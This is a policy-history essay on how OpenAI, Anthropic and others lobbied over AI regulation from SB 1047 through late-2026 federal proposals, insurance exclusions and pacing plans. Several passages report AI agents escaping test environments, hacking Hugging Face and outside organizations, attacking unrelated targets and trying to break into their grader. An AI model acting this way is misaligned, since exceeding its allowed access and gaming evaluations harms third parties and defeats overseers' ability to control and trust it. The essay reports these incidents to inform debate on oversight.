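### OpenAI and Anthropic on California's first bill

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047. The original bill would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). This was weaker than licensing, because developers would have made that determination themselves.

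OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. It argued that dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons were a national security matter, that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that differing state laws would drive companies out of California. These are respectable arguments, but the three bills in Congress that OpenAI said it supported would have backed a federal AI safety institute, shared computing resources with researchers, and paid for education. None would have created the licenses Altman had suggested.

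Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on the same day. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill*. Legislators had by then dropped a proposed state regulator, Fortune (2024) reported, but Anthropic still worried about overly broad enforcement. Some former OpenAI employees complained that Altman had called for regulation but opposed it once a bill was proposed.

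Investors and business users mostly sided with OpenAI. In a letter, the venture capital industry's trade association, NVCA (2024), said the bill would add burdens without proportional safety benefits. It also objected that a state law was unnecessary because an executive order from President Joe Biden already required developers to report on certain powerful models. Congress had never passed those rules, so the next president could revoke the order, and Trump did so on his first day in office, five months after the letter.

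The legislature approved SB 1047 by a wide margin, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He said it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the most advanced models.

### A milder law, and a request to toughen it

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, requires large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and respond to safety incidents. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to the state, and they cannot punish employees who report serious dangers.

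In August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote to Newsom proposing that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI already had a federal agreement and had just announced that it would sign the European code, so it would have satisfied California's law without doing anything new.

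Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It would have preferred a federal law, but said that AI would advance before Washington reached consensus. The endorsement helped the bill's supporters and probably placed little burden on Anthropic, which already published a safety policy of the kind the bill required. Legislators had also softened the bill by reducing the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowing some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For any company that qualifies as a large frontier developer, one maximum fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

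Newsom signed the law on 29 September (Office of Governor Newsom, 2025). OpenAI and Meta made polite statements about it afterward, though trade groups that include some of these companies had urged a veto. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law could squeeze out start-ups and entrench the biggest companies. This common worry about regulatory capture is weak here because the revenue threshold spares small companies the heaviest duties. The law is little evidence of agreement between parties, since its sponsor and the governor were both Democrats in a state where Democrats had large legislative majorities.

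OpenAI changed its position again in August 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that in July two of the company's models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, without triggering any disclosure rule. Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken out of tests and infiltrated three outside organizations. OpenAI now wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for such incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen security throughout development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

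This request is more believable than the one in 2023 because it was specific and would have applied to a failure OpenAI had just had, in a state that could act on it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, connected the request to the hacking. OpenAI had obvious reasons to look responsible and would probably have had to improve its monitoring anyway, but the rule would have made the next such failure harder to keep private.

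### Super PACs on both sides

In August 2025, AI executives and investors set up Leading the Future, a large network of super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not give to candidates' campaigns. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single national standard that would preempt state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors. Meta started its own super PACs.

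The rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. Urwin, in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, describes how former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, founded it and Anthropic announced a $20 million donation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic did not allow its donations to the group's nonprofit arm to be spent on elections. Amodei also gave $1 million personally.

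Spending is better evidence of what people want than testimony, and the donations show that the developers' leaders disagreed about regulation, even if their testimony at hearings was similar. Anthropic paid for a campaign to have itself regulated. This seems to go against its interests, but the same rules would bind OpenAI and might favor whichever company was better prepared for them. Brockman paid to prevent state laws like the one OpenAI would ask California to strengthen a year later.

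Both networks had separate arms for Republicans and Democrats, so neither side was trying to make AI regulation a one-party issue. By Sledge's count, they spent $50.7 million on the primaries, 42% of it on one Democratic candidate, Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed and Public First supported. Bores helped write New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier developers. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not much of a victory for opponents of regulation.

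The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost in November, though their defeats may have had little to do with AI. The industry's spending had not secured a reliable majority for or against new rules, and because the industry was divided, a member of Congress from either party could find AI money to support either position.

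### What insurers stopped covering

Insurers have said less publicly about AI, but some have turned down business because of it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts*, that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from corporate policies. WR Berkley's proposal would apply to any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG told regulators in Illinois that claims from generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, were likely to increase, but that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

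In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, offered insurers three standard, optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and what insurers call personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The second removes coverage only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to policies covering finished products and completed work. An insurer that added the broadest exclusion to a shop's general liability policy would no longer pay if the shop's chatbot libeled someone or gave advice that injured a customer.

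Insurers worry in particular about systemic, correlated losses, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million to an AI error in a given year. The average annual cost is $100 million. If the errors are unrelated, the total will almost always be between $70 million and $130 million, so the insurer can charge each customer $13,000 and be fairly confident it can pay every claim.

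Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and that once a century a fault in it hits all of them together. Claims still average $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing for 99 years and $10 billion in the other one. A year's premiums would cover 1.3% of that, so the insurer would need to save 77 years of premiums to pay in full. Adding customers, which helped in the first case, makes this one worse. Real AI losses are somewhere between the two cases, and nobody has enough history to know where.

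An insurer that cannot price a risk may refuse to cover it even if it does not expect a disaster, as with nuclear reactors in 1957. The cases that worried insurers were also fairly ordinary. In one, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google for defamation over an AI-generated search summary. The exclusions are good evidence that insurers could not price AI errors, but poor evidence about whether AI might escape human control.

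Insurers' retreat from AI has been only partial. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* describes most AI exclusions as nearly absolute in scope but not yet standard, and therefore relatively easy to avoid. In April 2026 the law firm Jones Day (2026) advised businesses to negotiate to remove or narrow the exclusions, and noted that some insurers had begun selling policies specifically for AI. The OECD's *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* favors insurers keeping the cover and rewarding customers for managing the risk. Insurers could then act as private regulators of AI, as they sometimes do for factories and ships.

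Congress had passed nothing in response to the exclusions by August 2026. One reason is that states regulate insurance, so the insurers took their doubts to the state officials who approve policy wording. Another is that the exclusions had not stopped anyone from using AI, because a business that loses its AI cover can carry on without it. By contrast, when insurers excluded terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, some lenders would not finance buildings without terrorism cover, so Congress created a federal backstop the following year. If lenders or large customers start to insist on AI insurance, Congress may hear much more about the exclusions, though the precedents of 1957 and 2002 suggest that it would offer public money before it restricted the technology.

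### The bailout dispute of November 2025

Investors questioned whether AI companies would ever earn enough to pay for what they were building. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion. The commitments averaged $175 billion a year, nearly nine times that figure.

On 5 November OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide a "backstop" for the financing of chips. With such a loan guarantee, the government promises to pay lenders if the borrower cannot, so lenders charge less interest and taxpayers take on the risk. Friar withdrew the word within hours and said OpenAI was not seeking a federal backstop.

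David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He said the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who disagreed with Sacks on most other issues, also objected to taxpayers rescuing AI companies. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, although it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories.

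The parties agreed quickly because the question was about public money, as it had been with the breeder reactor at Clinch River. Neither party had to give anything up, since OpenAI had dropped the idea and there was no bill to vote on. Their agreement did not limit what developers could build with private money.

The dispute also provided little evidence about whether AI is safe. An investor who thinks AI is overvalued expects it to disappoint, while a researcher who fears losing control of it expects it to succeed. Both are skeptics, but for conflicting reasons, and a senator who hears both might reasonably conclude that the industry has no consistent view. The investors most active in politics, such as Andreessen and Horowitz, were optimistic about AI and wanted fewer rules.

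### Companies that use AI

Business customers might seem the best placed to persuade both parties, because they are numerous, respectable and exposed to other companies' mistakes. At the 2023 hearing, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said that health care, financial and logistics companies in Nashville had already told her they were concerned about AI, even as they looked for ways to use it. She later helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1.

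The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, their largest organization, did not turn such worries into support for a law. In August 2024 its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) accepted that government had a role in reducing AI's risks, but called the California bill's requirements premature and asked Newsom to veto it. Customers gain from safer models, but they lose if rules make those models more expensive or delay them. Businesses that disliked the new insurance exclusions could also bargain with their insurer or choose another, which was easier than seeking a law. Seven large companies formed a council to press AI developers for better terms, but not until November 2026.

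### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier." The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

The letter said companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then advance faster than people could understand or control. It said society might need "the option to buy time." The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or say what would justify a slowdown, who would decide on it, or how long it should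 last.

They turned to the government because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies get 3 points each if both slow down and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would get by slowing down together. An outside authority that can check and enforce an agreement removes the temptation to race. The companies could not easily make the agreement themselves, and one OpenAI signatory, Geoff Penington, mentioned antitrust law as an obstacle.

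The same reasoning weakens the letter as a statement against interest, because a company that slows down together with its rivals keeps its place in the market. But many signatories presumably owned shares in their employers, and a slowdown could reduce the value of the whole industry. They also had little to gain from frightening customers a week after news that an OpenAI model had hacked another company. On balance, the letter is fairly good evidence that many knowledgeable people were worried.

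Only a minority of employees signed the letter, so it isn't evidence that most shared its concerns. Figures in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, based on LinkedIn employee counts, put the signatories at about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Hardly anyone at Elon Musk's xAI seems to have signed. The total had grown to 1,224 a day after the launch. Mowshowitz thought the vague wording was worth accepting to get so many prominent names. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default, complained that the letter was "softpedaling." Because the letter was mild, politicians of either party could also easily welcome it without promising anything.

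### What the government had done by August 2026

The Trump administration had already begun to control the release of some models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release, and it stated explicitly that it did not create a license. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, until 1 July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and divided it into restricted tiers, after officials decided its capabilities were similar to those that had prompted the action against Anthropic.

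In October an analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that the result amounted to licensing in practice. Altman had proposed licenses to Congress three years earlier, but his proposal is unlikely to have led to these. OpenAI had since asked for regulation that would not slow it down, and an administration that had campaigned against AI rules acted because of what particular models could do. The employees' letter cannot have been responsible either, because it came more than six weeks after the Commerce Department's order. The companies may have contributed by alarming officials with reports on their own models' hacking abilities, but that is different from asking for a law.

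The administration could impose these restrictions in days without votes from either party, so they were poor evidence of cross-party agreement. With few published rules, it could lift or change them just as quickly, which made them an uncertain protection for anyone who thought the danger would outlast one presidency.

Members of Congress from both parties did work together, but with less effect. A House committee approved an AI security bill by 29 votes to 0. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a draft AI bill. Warren and Hawley wrote a joint letter about data centers. The committee vote was the strongest sign of agreement of the three, since members had to take a position on a specific bill. None of the three could bind a company by itself.

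Business doubt does not seem to have been the main cause of any of them. Republicans and Democrats have their own reasons to support a security bill, because they are concerned about hacking and foreign rivals. Obernolte had long wanted a national framework for AI. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz wanted one too, but their objection was to following different state laws, and a developer can object to that while being entirely confident in its technology.

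The letter from Warren and Hawley was the least influenced by the industry's doubts. Urwin notes that data centers have raised electricity bills for people living near them. Those neighbors can object to higher bills whatever they think of AI. In November 2026 voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public despised data center construction.

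## AI company leaders ask to be regulated, September to December 2026

The AI employees who signed the July letter wanted the option of slowing down but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In September the heads of several frontier developers said that the industry should slow down, and on 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI published their proposed limits. Republicans and Democrats sponsored AI bills together throughout these months, but none had become law by early December.

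### A resignation and an essay

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*, Coxon thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as people intend (alignment), put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models low-risk. Coxon gave up a salary by resigning, so his resignation is better evidence of sincerity than a signature on a letter.

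In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published days later on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face in July. They had worked as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could hijack computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

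His plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a limit on the speed of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The other two depended on its competitors, governments and China.

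*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Altman agreed with the essay within hours, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose AI business is now part of SpaceX, backed its general direction. OpenAI had published its own request a few days earlier. The company wanted mandatory national safety requirements, including common tests, independent assessments and clear rules for reporting incidents, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Altman said that AI should progress more slowly "than it otherwise could" but that progress would still be rapid.

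### Trump and Johnson refuse

In Ireland that Sunday, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Basu, 2026, *Washington's AI paralysis*). On Monday 14 September he published the post calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and asking when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He compared the warnings to his two impeachments and the investigation of his links with Russia. He also wrote that China's president had promised not to stand in AI's way, and that AI and data centers would do more for the economy than oil or the internet.

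Republican voters could tell from the comparison with impeachment which side to take. The point about China was a substantive argument, which Amodei had partly anticipated by proposing that the United States keep restricting exports of advanced chips while it negotiated.

David Sacks, who now co-chairs Trump's council on science and technology, said the companies should simply slow themselves down. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that they did not need Congress for that. He told NBC that he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution," and proposed a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies. The House then left, without acting on AI, for a six-week recess that ran past Election Day.

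At least one Republican changed position because of an executive's warning. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said that Amodei had convinced him "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Rogers spoke before Trump posted his accusation of fraud, so he could agree with Amodei without openly contradicting it. He was running in a swing state, so he may also have had electoral reasons.

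### Sponsors from both parties

Several members of Congress were already working across party lines. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described new cooperation in the week after AI employees went public with their fears. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were founding a group of House members to represent small AI businesses.

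| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (R), Lori Trahan (D) and others | Set national rules for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Josh Hawley (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | Create a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Ted Lieu (D), Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a "kill switch" that a person can activate |
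| Thune–Klobuchar plan | John Thune (R), Amy Klobuchar (D) | Require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development |

These alliances predate the company leaders' September requests. Obernolte and his cosponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), seven weeks before Amodei's essay. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill the previous year, and Lieu and Moran's bill also came before the essay. The warnings gave the sponsors a reason to press harder and a better chance of attention.

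The AI companies' accidents may have helped the case for regulation more than their essays did. In their letter to congressional leaders, Hawley and Blumenthal said that groups of AI agents hacking into public websites had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." A senator who distrusts Altman can still believe that OpenAI's agents attacked another company, because that company can confirm it.

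Sanders and Casar, neither of whom is a Republican, proposed the harshest measure, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. The other proposals in the table have sponsors from both parties but would let AI development continue. These proposals also divided the companies. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that in mid-September OpenAI was the strongest supporter of cross-party talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. So two companies that both wanted a slowdown could disagree about whether a bill was strong enough to support.

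### The White House accord and its deadlines

Two weeks after calling the fears a hoax, Trump hosted the AI executives at the White House. On 29 September they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. The accord is voluntary, but Amodei later acknowledged that it encouraged AI companies to take steps similar to embedding outside evaluators, which he had asked for.

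On 3 December the White House set deadlines for these promises. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The deadlines make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its word, but the accord is still not law. Meta and Nvidia agreed to the deadlines even though their leaders had rejected a coordinated slowdown, which suggests that the accord requires much less than Amodei wanted. Without a statute, a company could still train its next model after an auditor reported that its controls were poor, unless the government found some other power to stop it, as the Commerce Department had done with export controls in June.

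The accord may also have made a law seem less urgent to Republicans reluctant to vote for one. In the 1970s, opponents of laws on genetic engineering could point to existing research rules. A Republican who did not want to defy Trump could now make a similar argument about the accord.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic's bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

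The requirement to persuade a judge that a disaster is imminent would be hard to meet. If officials think a model has a 5% chance of helping someone cause a disaster within the next few years, they may have good reason to stop its release, but they would struggle to show that the disaster is imminent. By the time the evidence was strong enough, the model might already be in use.

The bill would also have preempted some state laws, although Anthropic had broadly opposed preemption, and it defined an AI catastrophe as an incident that caused at least 50 deaths. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that an Anthropic policy official then withdrew parts of the bill. The company told critics that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Anthropic said it opposed preemption unless Congress also set rigorous federal rules. California's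 law and some others also define catastrophe partly by the number of people killed, so the 50-death threshold was less unusual than the reaction suggested.

The draft is useful evidence because Anthropic did not write it for the public. Company leaders can ask for strict rules in an essay and leave their lobbyists to seek exceptions. The leak gave critics a text in which Anthropic had asked for less than its public warnings seemed to justify. It does not prove that Amodei was insincere, since a company may propose a weak bill because it thinks a strong one cannot pass.

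### Lawmakers lose patience with the messengers

Eight days after the leak, Curi found members of both parties complaining about AI executives. John Curtis, a Utah Republican, said it was hard to imagine a group "more out of touch with everyday Americans." Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Amodei objecting to his "panic-inducing commentary." Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, said nobody could trust billionaires to make decisions about safety. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wanted his party to campaign against the industry's political money.

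The Republicans and Democrats had opposite complaints. Moreno thought Amodei was frightening people too much, whereas Khanna's argument supported regulating companies whatever their leaders asked for. Distrust of the executives did not bring these two Republicans and two Democrats closer to a common bill, because it could lead a Republican to ignore the danger and a Democrat to seek stricter rules.

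Anthropic had also annoyed the administration. Amodei attended the late-September gathering with Trump without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the next evening. One official accused it of "hiding the ball." Anthropic said it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once it finished its reviews.

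This was a poor way to build trust in a warning about AI. An executive who tells the president that the industry needs supervision is more persuasive if he also volunteers the bad news about his own models. Officials had reason to doubt Anthropic's candor, but the incidents supported what Amodei had been saying and gave officials reason to take his argument more seriously.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator whose campaign had divided the AI industry's donors, called OpenAI's policy proposals vague and said the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. OpenAI replied that it had worked with both parties and with state governments across the country.

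### The essays of 30 November

Anthropic and OpenAI asked again to be regulated on 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contained proposals specific enough to turn into a bill. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they licensed, would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. It would also stop companies from passing certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved to match.

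The newest idea was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei compared this to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. He was worried about an extreme case in which each AI system would build the next without any person understanding or intervening in the process.

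He still opposed a general pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that he would accept a pause if governments could verify it and it was "truly global," including China. He thought this unlikely.

Several of these proposals were stricter than the bill that had leaked six weeks earlier. Evaluators outside the government would now need a license. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling," so states could go further in most areas. Companies that followed the federal rules would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. The backlash may have changed Anthropic's position, or the essay may have been easier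 to make strict because it was only an outline. Anthropic's next draft for Congress will show which explanation is better.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*: there should be changing limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. Amodei believed that the right choices could make the risks very small, but Altman and Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be "beyond our control" if it was far beyond human understanding.

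Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged rival companies to use a measure called perplexity for limits like these. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5.

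A regulator could use perplexity to compare models from different companies if they all predicted the same text and none had seen it in training. But perplexity does not measure how dangerous a model is. Two models could predict text equally well even if one was much more willing to deceive people. OpenAI had suggested a measure without saying where the limit should be, and Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called OpenAI's principles a fancy way of saying that there were no limits. That seems too harsh, because requiring proof of safeguards would be a real restriction if someone outside the company judged the proof. Under Altman's own summary, though, the limits could rise as safety measures improve.

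Other leaders offered general support on the same day or soon after. Hassabis endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. In an interview that week, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation."

### What the companies were offering to give up

| Company | What its leaders asked for | Likely cost to the company |
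|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mandatory testing, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a stronger model helps build the next, and government power to block models | Slower research, and lost sales if the government blocked a model |
| OpenAI | Shared limits on capability, with proof of safeguards at each threshold | Impossible to estimate until someone sets the limits |
| Google DeepMind | A global pact to keep humans in control of AI | Small, unless governments add detailed rules |

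Anthropic stood to lose the most from its request because it was the most detailed. The company already knew from the Commerce Department's June order what a blocked model could mean. The waiting period would probably also hurt a leading developer more than one that was behind, because the leader would be holding back a better model.

But the government was already restricting models without a law. Amodei asked for a well-defined process that would prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." His proposal would hurt Anthropic compared with no regulation, but published rules might be better for the company than another unpredictable order like the one in June. In 2007 Duke Energy had similar reasons to prefer a carbon cap written by Congress to whatever the EPA might impose.

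The companies also wanted competitors to share the burden. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." Like the July letter, the request is therefore a weaker statement against interest than an offer to slow down whatever competitors did.

None of the companies asked for rules likely to ruin it. The ban that Sanders and Casar proposed might do that, but Amodei opposed stopping development, and Altman and Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. The answer to Trump's question is that industry leaders have often called for regulation, as DuPont did in 1986 when it accepted limits on CFCs. Like the AI companies, they have usually asked for rules they expected their companies could survive.

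### Delays, and a rise in the share price

Sacks had told the companies to slow themselves down, and Anthropic then did so to some extent by postponing the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to Amodei, and that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment.

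Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists several other steps Anthropic took. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company would not use it for research meant to make later models more capable. It was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including some senior staff responsible for improving its models. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse. Amodei called these measures experiments, so Anthropic could end them.

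The six-week training delay and Anthropic's 14-day wait were expensive, but they may not slow AI very much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated their effects with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, the training delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thought this was slightly too low. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

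Even the wait that Amodei wanted in law would have a limited effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay would be short because companies would continue their research with the best model they were already allowed to use, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. In September, Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two.

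These forecasts depend on uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI can improve itself, and both sets of calculations come from one model, so neither independently confirms the other. The reasoning behind them is still fairly convincing, because a company can delay one expensive training run while its researchers keep working on everything else.

Investors did not treat the announcement as a disaster either. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81 billion. The shares later fell below their initial price of $83, but on the day of the essay they rose about 8% in early trading to $98.85, 19% above the initial price. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the company was facing growing criticism from safety advocates who had once been its closest allies.

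The rise in the share price has at least two plausible explanations. Shareholders may have thought that better security would prevent a costly accident or another government order, or they may have expected the delay to have little effect on sales. Either would make the pause less of a sacrifice than it first appears. But Amodei could not have been sure of the reaction in advance, and a product delay is unlikely to have been an attempt to raise the share price.

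OpenAI made at least one similar commitment, to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Both companies were also thinking about investors when they talked about safety. Curi reported that regulators wondered whether the companies' habit of releasing bad news on Friday nights and weekends was meant to limit the damage before they sold shares to the public, or came from inexperience.

Employees were sometimes more worried than their leaders. VandeHei and Allen reported that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei's delays may therefore have helped to keep staff as well as to reduce risk. Delays made to keep staff would still be evidence of doubt within the industry, but among the people who build the models rather than the executives.

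### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture." He argued that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," especially if they sell a single family of models. He also thought the plan could not work for the many small models that businesses were adapting for their own use.

Suppose, for example, that every model needed a $2 million assessment. A large lab with one family of models and $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of its revenue. A small company that adapts models for 50 customers and earns $1 million from each would owe $100 million, twice its revenue, and would have to close.

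Amodei's plan would exempt the small company, because it applies only to developers at or near the frontier. The FRONTIER Act also varies its requirements with the size of the developer. Sacks's objection is more relevant to a start-up that hopes to build a frontier model. But training such a model is so expensive that a few million dollars for testing would probably not be the main obstacle. A long wait for approval might be, if the start-up had to keep paying its staff and lenders in the meantime.

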